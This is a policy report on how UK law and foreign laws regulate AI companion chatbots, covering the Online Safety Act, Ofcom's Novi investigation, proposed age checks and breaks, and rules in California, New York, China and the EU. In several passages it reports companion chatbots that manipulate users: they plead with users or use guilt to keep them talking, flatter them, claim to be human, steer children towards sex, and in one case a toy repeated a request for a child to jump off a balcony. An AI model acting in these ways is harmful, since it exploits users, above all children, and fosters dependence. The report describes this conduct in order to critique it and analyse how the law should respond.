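An app is a user-to-user service if it lets people create characters and offer them to others. Ofcom wrote in its 2024 open letter that this includes services with a library of chatbots that imitate real or fictional people, and that any text, images or videos these chatbots produce count as user-generated content.

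Ofcom treats a character's replies as content from the user who created the character. This is more practical than treating them as the company's own content, because otherwise the provider of a service that hosted a "virtual clone" of a dead child could avoid its duties on the grounds that its software had supplied the words. A company could still object that its own model writes the replies, and it is a little odd to call the user the author when they supply a ten-line description of a detective and the model writes 10,000 words of dialogue.

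The provider must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to reduce that risk and give people an easy way to report the content. It must also assess whether children are likely to use the service. If they are, it must assess the risks to them and protect them from harmful content.

These duties cover user-generated content, so they may apply unevenly on an app that also has its own characters. Suppose Ada, a character the company wrote, and the detective, one a user wrote, give a child the same dangerous advice. The detective's message would be user-generated content, but Ada's might not be, although the same model generated both.

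#### Assistants that search the web

A general-purpose assistant can be a search service if it searches live websites. Ofcom's example is a tool that answers a health question with results from medical websites and patient forums. The provider must then assess and reduce the risk of people encountering illegal content, or children encountering harmful content, through the tool's results.

How the Act applies is less clear when the same assistant acts as a companion. A user might ask it for a restaurant near her office, which it looks up, and then ask whether her boyfriend still loves her, which it answers without searching. The Act's duties for search services concern what people encounter in or through search results, so the second answer may fall outside those duties even though the service as a whole is within the Act.

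Ofcom has not settled how the Act applies to every assistant. Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, reported Ofcom's admission that chatbots such as ChatGPT are in a grey area. Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, described Ofcom's approach as "case by case". That approach is reasonable when products change every few months, but it makes it hard for companies to know their duties in advance.

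An assistant that searches the web and has a group chat belongs to two categories. The Act calls it a combined service, and its provider has both sets of duties.

#### Erotic chatbots

A company that offers pornography through a chatbot must ensure that children can't normally encounter it. Section 81 of the Act requires age verification or age estimation that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Asking users to tick a box confirming that they are over 18 would not be enough. The duty applies even if an algorithm made the pictures, because section 79 includes pornography that a provider publishes through an automated tool.

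However, the same section excludes pornography that consists only of text. Bristows' *The Safety Net* (2026), a law firm's guide for pornography providers, explains that text with an emoji or a non-pornographic GIF is still excluded. So if Ada describes sex to Sam only in text, however explicitly, the app has no duty to check his age under these rules. Readers of Ofcom's short explainer could think the app does have this duty, because the explainer includes the condition that a chatbot "cannot generate pornographic content".

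Excluding text from the pornography rules makes more sense for novels than for AI companions. A written sex scene is the same for every reader, but a companion can ask a 14-year-old what he likes and adapt to his answer. Voice features complicate the exclusion because the Act covers audio, so the same explicit reply could be exempt as text but fall under the pornography rules when a synthesiser reads it aloud.

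### Duties about content and harm from interaction

Even when the Act covers a companion, its duties may not address dependence. If the 12-year-old who brings her quarrels to a chatbot has chosen a character that another user published, the provider must try to keep pornography and encouragement of suicide or self-harm away from her, but the sympathetic replies she comes to rely on are neither of these.

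In a commentary on AI companions, the Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, criticises the Act for regulating a chatbot's output like any other user content, which it says "treats symptoms rather than the disease". It argues that the deeper risk is that companies design chatbots to make users believe the chatbots care about them.

This criticism is broadly right about adults, for whom the Act's duties mainly concern illegal content. For example, it is legal for a chatbot to tell a lonely widower every night that it would miss him. The Act goes further for children than the criticism suggests. If children are likely to use a user-to-user service, section 12 requires its provider to take measures in the "design or operation of the service" to manage risks to them.

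The rules on risk assessment also refer to features that affect how much children use a service, such as videos that play automatically. Characters that plead with users not to leave seem to be another example. The Act's definition of harm includes harm from the way content reaches someone, such as when it is sent to them repeatedly. Ofcom could use these provisions to argue that a provider should assess and reduce the pressure its characters put on children to keep talking.

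The argument has two weaknesses. First, the duties still centre on content that is harmful to children. This includes the kinds the Act lists, such as self-harm content and bullying, and any other content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK. A company could argue that reassuring messages don't present such a risk, since most children who read one aren't harmed.

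The second weakness is that the experiments on companions studied adults and mostly found small average effects. Ofcom would find it hard to show from them that ordinary, friendly messages cause significant harm to many children. It might do better to focus on messages that use guilt to stop a child leaving, because a provider can change those without deciding how much comfort is too much.

*Artificial Intimacy* recognises that the risks of AI companions extend beyond individual messages, but this does not change providers' duties. A one-to-one companion without search or pornography would remain outside the Act even if Ofcom adopted the broadest reading of section 12.

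*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* notes that the Act restricts children's access to pornographic companions, and recommends that the AI Security Institute assess whether social and romantic companions need age limits too. Visits to romantic and sexual sites tend to be shorter than visits to mixed-use services, so the Act's age checks may mainly keep children off the sites where users form weaker habits.

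### The Novi investigation

Ofcom's investigation of Novi Ltd shows what enforcement against a companion service looks like in practice. Novi runs the AI character service Joi.com. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) records that the case opened on 15 January 2026 and concerns two possible failures:

- Under section 12, Novi may not have used highly effective age assurance to keep children from encountering pornography.
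- Under section 36, it may not have carried out, and kept a written record of, an assessment of whether children were likely to use the service.

Section 12 applies to user-to-user services, so Ofcom is evidently treating Joi.com as one. In its case summary, Ofcom does not identify the feature that lets users share content. If Ofcom had regarded the site only as a publisher of its own pornography, it could have relied on section 81. Both sections impose much the same basic requirement for strong age checks, but a user-to-user service also has duties about illegal content and other material that harms children.

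The Novi case came out of an enforcement programme on age checks that Ofcom began in January 2025. The programme concentrated at first on sites that publish their own pornography, and in July 2025 Ofcom added sites where users can share it. By the day it opened the Novi case, Ofcom had begun investigations into 94 sites and apps under the Act.

Three days earlier, Ofcom had opened a wider investigation into X over Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network. *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm Katten, explains that Ofcom was examining whether X had assessed the risk of illegal content before introducing or changing Grok. Ofcom was also looking at the removal of illegal images, the protection of children and users' privacy. It was investigating these issues because people had reportedly used Grok to make and share sexual images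 of real people on a network with many users. Like the Novi case, this investigation does not concern dependence.

#### Where the case stands

Ofcom lists its investigation into Novi as open and had announced no decision by early December 2026. Opening a case means Ofcom has concerns, but it has not found that Novi broke the law.

Ofcom first gathers evidence, and it can legally require a company to supply information. If it thinks the company has failed in its duties, it issues a provisional decision and gives the company a chance to respond before making a final decision.

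Other age-check cases give some idea of how long this takes. Ofcom opened its investigation of AVS, a company with several pornography sites, and sent it a formal information request on 30 July 2025, then issued a provisional notice in October, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of fapello.com's compliance* (2025) closed after nine months. The Novi case has been open for more than ten months, but its length is weak evidence of its likely result.

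#### Possible penalties

If Ofcom finds a breach, it can require Novi to take specific steps to comply. It can also fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as Ofcom explained when it announced the investigation. The maximum is therefore £18 million for a company with qualifying revenue below £180 million.

Actual fines for missing age checks have been far lower:

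- Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* ended with a £50,000 fine under section 81. Itai Tech ran Undress.cc, a site that used AI to make nude images of people. Ofcom took into account that the company had blocked UK users soon after the investigation opened, but added £5,000 for its failure to comply with an information request.
- In September 2026 Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to respond to an information request.
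- Score Internet Group missed the deadline for introducing age checks but paid no penalty, because it introduced them in response to Ofcom's investigation, as the National Law Review reported.

These cases suggest that Novi could reduce a fine, or perhaps avoid one, by introducing proper checks quickly and answering Ofcom's questions. Strong checks would keep most children off Joi.com, while adults could still use the same characters.

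In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies or advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it in the UK. Ofcom can begin this process only while a site is still breaching its duties, as Oliver Griffiths, Ofcom's group director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in a letter of 6 October, *Online Safety Act – evidence session follow-up* (2026). If the company blocks UK users or introduces age checks, Ofcom cannot seek an order over an unpaid fine alone.

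Griffiths also wrote that recovering money from overseas companies with no UK assets can be particularly difficult. He suggested Parliament could allow such court orders over unpaid fines alone, and against sites that have blocked UK users but could easily return. A companion company could reopen by moving its characters and users' chat histories to a new web address. Ofcom would also like court orders to cover copies of a site without a new application each time.

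### Data protection and consumer law

Data protection law applies whenever a company handles personal data, so it can cover a chatbot that the Online Safety Act does not. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice over Snapchat's My AI chatbot. It had provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, including children aged 13 to 17. The regulator was satisfied with Snap's revised assessment and closed the case in May 2024.

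The case was about the risks of using people's data, so it did not establish a duty to prevent emotional dependence. But a companion's memory is largely personal data, and a company that properly assesses the privacy risks has to consider what it stores about a child and why.

Consumer law might apply to the terms on which companies sell AI companions. Phillips plans to examine these companies' contracts, as she did with DNA-testing companies. The contracts could be important to users who want to know whether a company may sell their conversations or withdraw a character they have paid for.

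## How UK law on chatbots is changing

When Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, ministers already had the power to bring one-to-one companions under the Online Safety Act, though only to deal with illegal content and crime. They had also promised to keep under-18s away from sexual chatbots and to make chatbots give children regular breaks, but companies did not have to do any of this yet.

The powers come from two Acts of Parliament that became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The Acts leave the details to regulations, which ministers write and both Houses of Parliament must approve. The table shows how far each measure had got by late November.

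| Measure | Stage | Expected start | Ofcom's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on AI services about illegal content (section 216A of the Online Safety Act) | Power in force since 29 April 2026, awaiting regulations | No date | Regulations can let it demand information, write codes and fine companies |
| Social media ban for under-16s (section 214A) | First regulations due by the end of 2026 | Spring 2027 | Enforcement and advice on age checks |
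| Under-18 ban on sexual chatbots and features | Announced in June 2026 | No date; regulations due by mid-2027 | Enforcement |
| Breaks for under-18s who use chatbots | Announced in July 2026 | No date; regulations due by mid-2027 | Probably enforcement |
| Action on harmful mental health advice | Ministers considering options | No date | Undecided; the medicines regulator is also involved |

### The power to cover one-to-one companions

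The Crime and Policing Act 2026 added section 216A to the Online Safety Act. This section lets the Secretary of State amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content. The regulations can also deal with people who use AI to commit "priority offences", the crimes that Act gives most weight.

Section 216A defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate content with AI, even if little of its content is made that way. Ada's app would qualify, although the Act does not cover it at present. Regulations could require Ada's maker to assess the risk of Ada producing illegal content, reduce that risk and handle complaints. Ministers can exempt some kinds of AI service. They can regulate a foreign service only if it has the links with the UK that already bring a foreign social network under the Act.

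A company's own characters do not currently count as users. Regulations could also change that, but they cannot change the Act's definition of harm.

The new section's main weakness for companions is that it covers only illegal content. If Ada encouraged Sam to take his own life, which is a crime when a person does it, regulations could require her maker to guard against that. If Sam were 13 and Ada praised him for skipping meals, the section would probably not help, because the Act generally treats promoting eating disorders as harmful to children rather than illegal. The section would not apply at all if Ada told him every night that she would miss him.

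The new duties would matter most to small companion apps, since the government says the Act already covers most of the chatbots popular with children. The Secretary of State must report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on progress towards the regulations, unless ministers have put a draft before Parliament by then.

A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objected to such wide-ranging powers. MPs can amend a bill line by line, but they can normally only accept or reject regulations. Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thought chatbots would probably need tailored rules, which would further complicate a law he already found too prescriptive.

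On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to go further by making it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* describes. The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

Two law firms describe the final Act differently. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act creates an offence for chatbots that generate prohibited content. Osborne Clarke lists narrower offences for AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and Clyde & Co may be referring to these. Neither firm describes an offence of making users dependent on a chatbot.

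### What the consultation led to

The government ran a consultation called "Growing up in the online world" from March to May 2026, and 116,211 people took part. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for online safety, announced its main decisions on 15 June in a progress statement, *Growing up in the online world* (2026). Its full response, also titled *Growing up in the online world* (2026), followed in July. Together they set out four measures on chatbots:

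- Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships.
- General-purpose chatbots will stay open to everyone, but users will have to prove they are over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.
- Chatbots will have to give under-18s regular breaks.
- The government will work with regulators on chatbots that give harmful mental health advice, and may ban children from some services if other measures fail.

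Chatbots that businesses typically use for work or customer service will be exempt from the July measures. DSIT left the detailed definitions to the regulations.

Respondents' concerns about chatbots covered friendship as well as sex. In the full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship, as did 68% of the 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. Respondents chose to take part, so the figures may not represent the country's views.

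Breaks are the government's main measure against emotional attachment, described in the July response as a "novel harm". The government has not decided how long or frequent the breaks should be, and will consult experts, including a panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner.

A compulsory break could help a child who has been talking to a character for three hours, but it would do little for a 12-year-old who consults a chatbot for five minutes after each quarrel. The average session on companion platforms is even shorter than that. Unless the regulations also cover such messages, a character could plead with the child to stay before the break starts and send a notification when it ends. DSIT acknowledged in June that emotionally manipulative features put children at risk, and said it was still looking at which parts of services create the greatest risks.

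The social media ban may unintentionally affect chatbots. The *Fact sheet* (2026) from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) says the government plans to follow Australia's model, which covers Snapchat. Children under 16 would presumably lose Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, along with the rest of the app, even though the chatbot rules would let them use ChatGPT.

The Starmer government, which ran the consultation, has since left office. By September, responsibility for online safety had passed from Liz Kendall at DSIT to Lisa Nandy at DCMS. The DCMS fact sheet, updated on 18 September, still included mandatory breaks, with the first regulations expected by the end of the year.

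On 8 September, Nandy also committed the government to a new law requiring major technology companies to build protections for children into devices (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). Apps that children use would also have to stop them seeing or sharing nudity. This could cover a companion app that sends nude pictures of its character, even if sex is not the app's main purpose.

### What "intimate functionality" means

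The phrase "similar intimate functionalities" comes from the June announcement. Andrew McStay of Bangor University writes in Tech Policy Press that the government, after describing the ban on sexual chatbots, said it would also restrict such functionalities for under-18s on chatbots more widely. *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, attributes the phrase to Kendall.

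Kendall seems to have used "intimate" to mean sexual. In *Liz Kendall's statement on children and social media*, she told MPs that the government would ban chatbots that offer sexualised content to under-18s, then promised to "restrict this functionality on general purpose chatbots too". But "intimate" can also describe a conversation about a bereavement, and the government has not defined the term.

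The June progress statement describes the restricted features in three ways, and the differences could decide which companies the rule affects.

| Wording in the statement | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction" | Only an erotic mode that the company built on purpose |
| "enable sexually explicit interaction" | Anything that makes such a conversation possible |
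| "enable sexually explicit or sexual role-playing content" | Also role-play that is sexual but not explicit |

Suppose a user who has not proved their age gets an ordinary assistant to write an explicit scene by saying it is for a novel. The company could reply under the first wording that it had not designed a feature for this, but it might be in breach under the second. Most capable language models can write a sex scene unless the developer prevents it, so the second wording amounts to a duty to stop them from doing so for anyone who has not passed an age check.

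It is also unclear whether the ban would cover romance without sex. CMS describes it as covering chatbots that mainly offer "sexual or romantic role-play", while the progress statement refers to sexual relationships. A character that tells a 15-year-old it loves her, but goes no further, would be covered under CMS's description but perhaps not under the government's.

### Who would have to check ages

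The company that provides the chatbot would have to check users' ages. It would check everyone before letting them into a sexual companion service, but on a general-purpose assistant it would check only those who wanted the sexual features. This rule would not require checks for an assistant that had no such features and reliably refused to imitate them.

Breaks for under-18s are hard to apply because a company must know which of its users are under 18. It could check everyone's age, or it could interrupt everyone who had not proved they were an adult. If the regulations covered voice assistants, Gordon, who is 71, might then have to show identification to talk to Alexa for an evening without interruption. Either approach would put some pressure on adults to prove their age, although the government has said it will not put general-purpose chatbots behind an age check.

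The fact sheet says that many adults will not need a new age check for social media, for example because their account is more than 16 years old or has a credit card attached. If ministers accepted the same evidence for chatbots, OpenAI could not use account age, because it only launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Google could use it for Gemini users whose Google accounts are more than 16 years old.

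DSIT asked Ofcom to advise by October on reliable ways to tell whether someone is over 16. The age limit for chatbots is 18, which is easier to check because adults are more likely to have suitable documents. The department accepted that more adults would have to prove their age, and said it had asked Ofcom to prioritise privacy and data security.

Privacy matters more in age checks for AI companions than for most websites, because a poorly designed system could link a user's passport to a year of private conversations. A company in Character.ai's position might then sell that data. DSIT is exploring reusable checks that would reduce this risk by letting people prove they are over an age limit without showing full identification each time.

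### How widely to draw the rule

McStay argues in Tech Policy Press that the government has chosen the wrong target. He and Vian Bakir surveyed teenagers who use AI companions, and 78% said they used ChatGPT. The most common reason for using a companion was advice, while romance and sex came last at around 5%. Just over half had confided something serious or important to an AI at least once. A rule about erotic features would affect almost none of this use, and it wouldn't stop a chatbot from telling a lonely teenager that nobody else would understand them.

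To find these users, the researchers screened 1,279 teenagers, about 79% of whom had used what the survey called a companion. Many were probably thinking of ordinary assistants, as with the Autonomy Institute's similar figure. This supports McStay's view that a special category of companion products would miss most of the use, though it also means much of that use may be ordinary. Two thirds of the users thought AI had no effect on their friendships, and 7% were withdrawing into relationships with it.

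McStay proposes that regulators draw on IEEE 7014.1-2026, the recommended practice on emulated empathy. He chaired the group that wrote it, so he is hardly a neutral judge of its merits. The practice distinguishes two kinds of empathy:

- Weak empathy means detecting a person's emotional state and responding to it, without feeling anything.
- Strong empathy, the human kind, adds feeling, solidarity and a sense of responsibility.

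A system emulates empathy when it has only weak empathy but appears to have strong empathy. McStay thinks "intimate functionality" should mean this. For example, when Ada asks about Sam's interview, he may believe she has been thinking about him all day.

The practice contains 29 voluntary recommendations. A company should explain weak empathy when someone signs up and again during long sessions, look for early signs of dependency, and direct distressed users to human help. McStay accepts that a standard has little effect until regulators refer to it in codes, guidance or purchasing rules.

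This describes the problem well, but it would make a very broad legal test. McStay says every general-purpose assistant tuned to sound warm has this property, which would include a maths tutor that congratulates a child for sticking with a hard question. He also admits that empathic design is extraordinarily hard to define in a statute, and that a rich developer could argue that its product falls just outside any definition. Telling users that AI cannot feel may not achieve much either. In his survey, 77% of teenage users already knew this, and knowing it does not necessarily stop someone from depending on a chatbot.

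In *Children Online*, the technology trade association techUK calls on the government to limit new AI duties to companion services and exempt AI features embedded in other products. It argues that the two carry different risks and that treating them alike would produce worse outcomes for children.

This would sensibly exclude the help chatbot in a shopping app. But it might also exempt My AI, which is embedded in Snapchat, and perhaps ChatGPT, which the teenagers in McStay's research used most.

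CMS adds that a ban could push children towards services with weaker protections. This is plausible, since 32% of children told Internet Matters that they had got round an age check. The most common method was giving a false date of birth, which works only where a company doesn't verify it. Stronger checks would stop this on services that comply with the law, but the services that ignore it would then be the easiest to enter.

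In the UK trial of friendlier and colder chatbots, participants did not find the friendlier versions significantly more helpful. This is some evidence that, under a wider rule, a company could make its assistant cooler towards teenagers without making it much worse at helping with homework, although the trial studied adults.

A rule could also restrict particular behaviour rather than sex or warmth in general. The government's safety guidance for educational products already warns against systems that "imply emotions, consciousness or personhood" or try to "cultivate personal relationships with users". Ministers could ban any chatbot from telling a child that it is human or pleading with a child who wants to leave. The ban would apply to both ChatGPT and Replika, and would still allow a maths tutoring chatbot to be encouraging. But it would not cover the 12-year-old's growing reliance on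 a chatbot whose replies are all kind and honest.

### What Ofcom's chair told MPs

Ofcom will have to enforce the chatbot rules alongside a social media ban that affects millions of children. On 20 October 2026, five weeks before the paper came out, Sir Ian Cheshire and Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to MPs on the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. The transcript is *The work of Ofcom* (2026).

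Cheshire thought Ofcom was about the right size but would need more resources for online safety, particularly for the ban. He said Ofcom's head of legal was in court that week, one of two people facing 50 lawyers from Meta, TikTok and X. A review of how Ofcom organises its online safety work was nearly complete. He said that if Ofcom reached the limits of the Act, it would look for other ways to act and might ask the government for more powers.

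In these opening answers, Cheshire brought up chatbots only when discussing Grok and its nude images of real people. He said Ofcom did not know what Grok had done until it investigated. Ofcom could easily face the same difficulty with companions, since their messages stay between the company and the user, while Grok's images had at least been shared on a public network. It would depend heavily on its power to demand information, but the Act does not give it that power over companion apps outside the Act's scope. Regulations under section 216A could do so, but only for work on illegal content and crime.

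DSIT told Ofcom in a June letter that enforcing the Act and the new ban must be a top priority, and the progress statement promised the necessary funding. By then Ofcom had opened more than 100 investigations and issued over £4 million in fines.

An Ofcom report found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Online Safety Act's child safety duties began. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, cited the report at a hearing on 3 November, *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Nine months is a short time to judge such a large law, but the finding is a reason not to expect quick results from extending the law to chatbots.

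### Responses to the paper

*Artificial Intimacy* appears to have drawn few public responses by early December 2026. Telecompaper reported the survey figures, but no minister, children's charity, AI company or civil liberties group seems to have replied in detail. Companies have less reason to respond quickly to a discussion paper than to a consultation on rules that would bind them.

Three days after the paper appeared, 52 MPs and peers called for shops to stop selling AI chatbot toys until they had been shown to be safe. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reported that one toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The politicians were not responding to Ofcom, but these toys are also AI companions, and the children who own them may be too young to read a warning.

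Earlier in the year, the Mental Health Foundation, a charity, told the government's consultation that companies can design unlicensed chatbots to foster dependency. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, said that when companion chatbots steer children towards sex, their behaviour resembles established patterns of grooming.

Before the consultation began, the online safety charity SWGfL responded to the government's plans for social media by warning that blanket bans "risk creating the illusion of safety" while companies keep unsafe designs. It wanted ministers to strengthen the Online Safety Act and hold companies responsible for how they design and run their services.

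## Rules on AI companions in other jurisdictions

California and New York already regulate how an AI companion behaves in conversation, which UK law barely does. Both states require companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and to remind users during some very long conversations that the companion is not human. China's rules also involve the family of a user in danger. The EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to tell people they are dealing with an AI. On 1 January 2027, New York will go much further for children by banning chatbots from flattering them or claiming to have feelings.

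Ofcom's short description of *Artificial Intimacy* refers to people in the UK and does not mention foreign law. The comparison below is this report's own and does not imply that Ofcom favours any of these approaches.

| Law | Services covered | Long conversations | Suicidal statements | Enforcement and maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Reminder every three hours for known minors | Crisis referral | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | In force since 1 January 2026 |
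| New York, first law | AI designed to simulate a relationship | Reminder every three hours for everyone | Crisis referral | Attorney general; $15,000 a day | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| New York, second law | Most conversational AI | No time rule | Ban on promoting or facilitating self-harm to minors | Attorney general; $25,000 per violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China, draft measures | AI that simulates a personality and interacts emotionally | Reminder after two hours | Help for users at risk; a person takes over in extreme cases | Regulators can issue warnings or suspend a service | Final version appears to be in force |
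| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI that interacts directly with people | None | None | Mainly national authorities; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | In force since 2 August 2026 |

### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. ChatGPT probably qualifies because the definition is based on what a chatbot can do. Smart speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. Gordon's old Alexa would presumably have been exempt, but an Alexa that runs on a large language model might not be.

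Every operator must have a procedure for keeping suicide and self-harm content out of its chatbot's replies and for referring users at risk to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the procedure. The operator has to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human.

The operator has further duties to users it knows are under 18. It must tell them they are talking to AI, and at least every three hours it must remind them of this and suggest a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling these users to engage in sexual conduct. These duties may not cover a 15-year-old who gives a false date of birth.

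SB 243 relies on lawsuits by injured users, rather than a regulator, for enforcement. A child who merely didn't receive a reminder might find it hard to prove an injury.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, which OpenAI supported, on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion, and submit to independent audits (California Legislature, 2026). Public prosecutors will be able to sue, as will children who suffer actual harm. The law also sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

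The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1119* (2026) amends the section of SB 243 that requires the reminders, and removes that section's special duties to users known to be minors. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January, so unless the removal has a later date, children could lose their three-hour reminders six months before the replacement duties begin.

### New York

New York's first law defines AI companions more narrowly than California's does. Under *Definitions* in New York's General Business Law, an AI companion must be designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help are exempt. OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers ChatGPT, but the maker of a product like Replika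 could not make the same argument.

New York General Business Law's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) prohibits providing an AI companion without a procedure for detecting suicidal or self-harm statements and referring the user to a crisis service. The law's *Notifications* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Both duties apply to users of every age, so they still cover users who give a false date of birth. Under the law's *Enforcement*, the attorney general can seek daily penalties.

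Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second law on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. That gave companies about nine weeks to prepare. The law covers nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation, but exempts customer service, workplace and technical tools. A public chatbot for technical help is exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else, so ChatGPT is very likely covered.

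The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that a chatbot must not use with minors. Some concern sexual content or encouragement of suicide, but others deal with the relationship itself. For example, the chatbot must not:

- suggest that it is human, alive or has human emotions
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user
- make emotional appeals or present opinions as its own
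- flatter the user
- use personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before
- encourage the user to keep secrets or avoid other people

These rules would prohibit many of the tactics De Freitas and colleagues found companions using when users say goodbye. They might also help the 12-year-old who brings every quarrel to a chatbot, because always taking her side could count as flattery. But the memory rule would stop the chatbot from using last month's quarrels to detect that she was becoming dependent on it. The ban on implying a professional relationship could even apply to a general chatbot that acts as a maths tutor.

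A company must check that users are adults before offering them these features, and a user's own claim is not enough. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the check must not depend entirely on government identification. Adults who refuse a check can still use the more restricted chatbot, which would fit the UK government's promise not to put general-purpose assistants behind an age check.

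### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like interactive AI in December 2025. They covered services offered to the public that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users. The draft required these services to make clear that the user was dealing with AI, suggest a pause after two hours of continuous use and let people leave easily. It barred them from offering emotional companionship to minors without a guardian's consent.

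The draft required the service to reply supportively and offer professional help if a conversation suggested a risk to the user's life. If the user explicitly said they intended to attempt suicide or self-harm, an employee had to take over the conversation and the company had to contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The final measures appear to have taken effect on 15 July 2026 and to be stricter than the draft about virtual partners for minors. They may also differ in other details.

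A human takeover could help in an emergency, but employees would then read some of a user's most private messages. A company with millions of users would need trained staff available all night. A small company might find it cheaper to end any conversation in which a user mentioned self-harm.

### The EU

Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to design their systems so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An app that advertises "AI girlfriends" might therefore need no further notice, even if one of its characters later claimed to be human.

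The Act also bans AI that exploits a person's age or other vulnerability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine for breaking this ban is higher, at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. An authority could use the ban against a companion that manipulated a child, but it would have to show that significant harm was likely. Article 50 is easier to enforce because an inspector can see whether a notice is there.

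The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply only to biometric data, as the Bennett School points out. They could cover software that detects sadness in a user's voice, but not software that infers it from typed messages. By contrast, New York's definition of emotion recognition includes text analysis.

*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that some vulnerabilities emerge only as a person keeps using a companion. A company that assesses users' vulnerability only when they sign up would miss these.

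### One conversation under four sets of rules

Suppose Maya, who is 15 and has given Ada's maker her real date of birth, starts talking to Ada at 8 p.m. At 10.15 she writes that she has been thinking about hurting herself, and at 11 she is still talking. The table shows what the company must do under the American laws now in force, the Chinese draft and Article 50.

| Time | California | New York | China (draft) | EU |
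|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m., conversation starts | Tell Maya that Ada is AI | Tell her that Ada is not human, unless it has already done so that day | Have a guardian's consent; tell her that Ada is AI | Tell her that Ada is AI, unless obvious |
| 10 p.m., two hours | Nothing | Nothing | Suggest a pause | Nothing |
| 10.15 p.m., self-harm | Refer her to a crisis service | Refer her to a crisis service | Respond supportively and offer professional help; if she states an intention to act, have a person take over and contact her guardian | Nothing |
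| 11 p.m., three hours | Suggest a break and remind her that Ada is not human | Remind her that Ada is not human | Nothing new | Nothing |

If Maya stopped at 10.50, neither American state would require a reminder. The laws do not define a "continuing" interaction, so it is unclear whether a half-hour dinner break would restart the count towards a reminder. After the crisis referral, Ada could go back to chatting about school. Neither state currently requires the company to tell Maya's parents or find out whether she contacted the crisis service.

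From January, New York's second law will also affect how Ada replies. Ada could urge Maya to call a crisis line, but saying "I'm scared of losing you" would probably be an unlawful emotional appeal. The next day, Ada could not draw on Maya's messages to ask whether she was safe, because they would be health information from an earlier session. The law has no exception for safety checks. New York's attorney general can write detailed rules, and safety checks would be a good subject for one.

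### Whether reminders and referrals work

No published experiment appears to have tested whether the reminders in these laws make people leave a conversation, sleep more or become less attached.

A notice that a companion is an AI may do little by itself because users typically know this already, as Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*. The notice is more useful when a character claims to be human, as some did to Phillips, but the user then receives contradictory messages from the same company.

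A suggestion to take a break has a different purpose, and might help someone who knows that Ada is software but has lost track of time. But three hours is a long wait when the average session lasts only minutes. A company could test shorter intervals by randomly assigning users to them and comparing how long they stayed, how soon they came back and how they felt. Chai's experiments on engagement show that companion companies can run tests on this scale.

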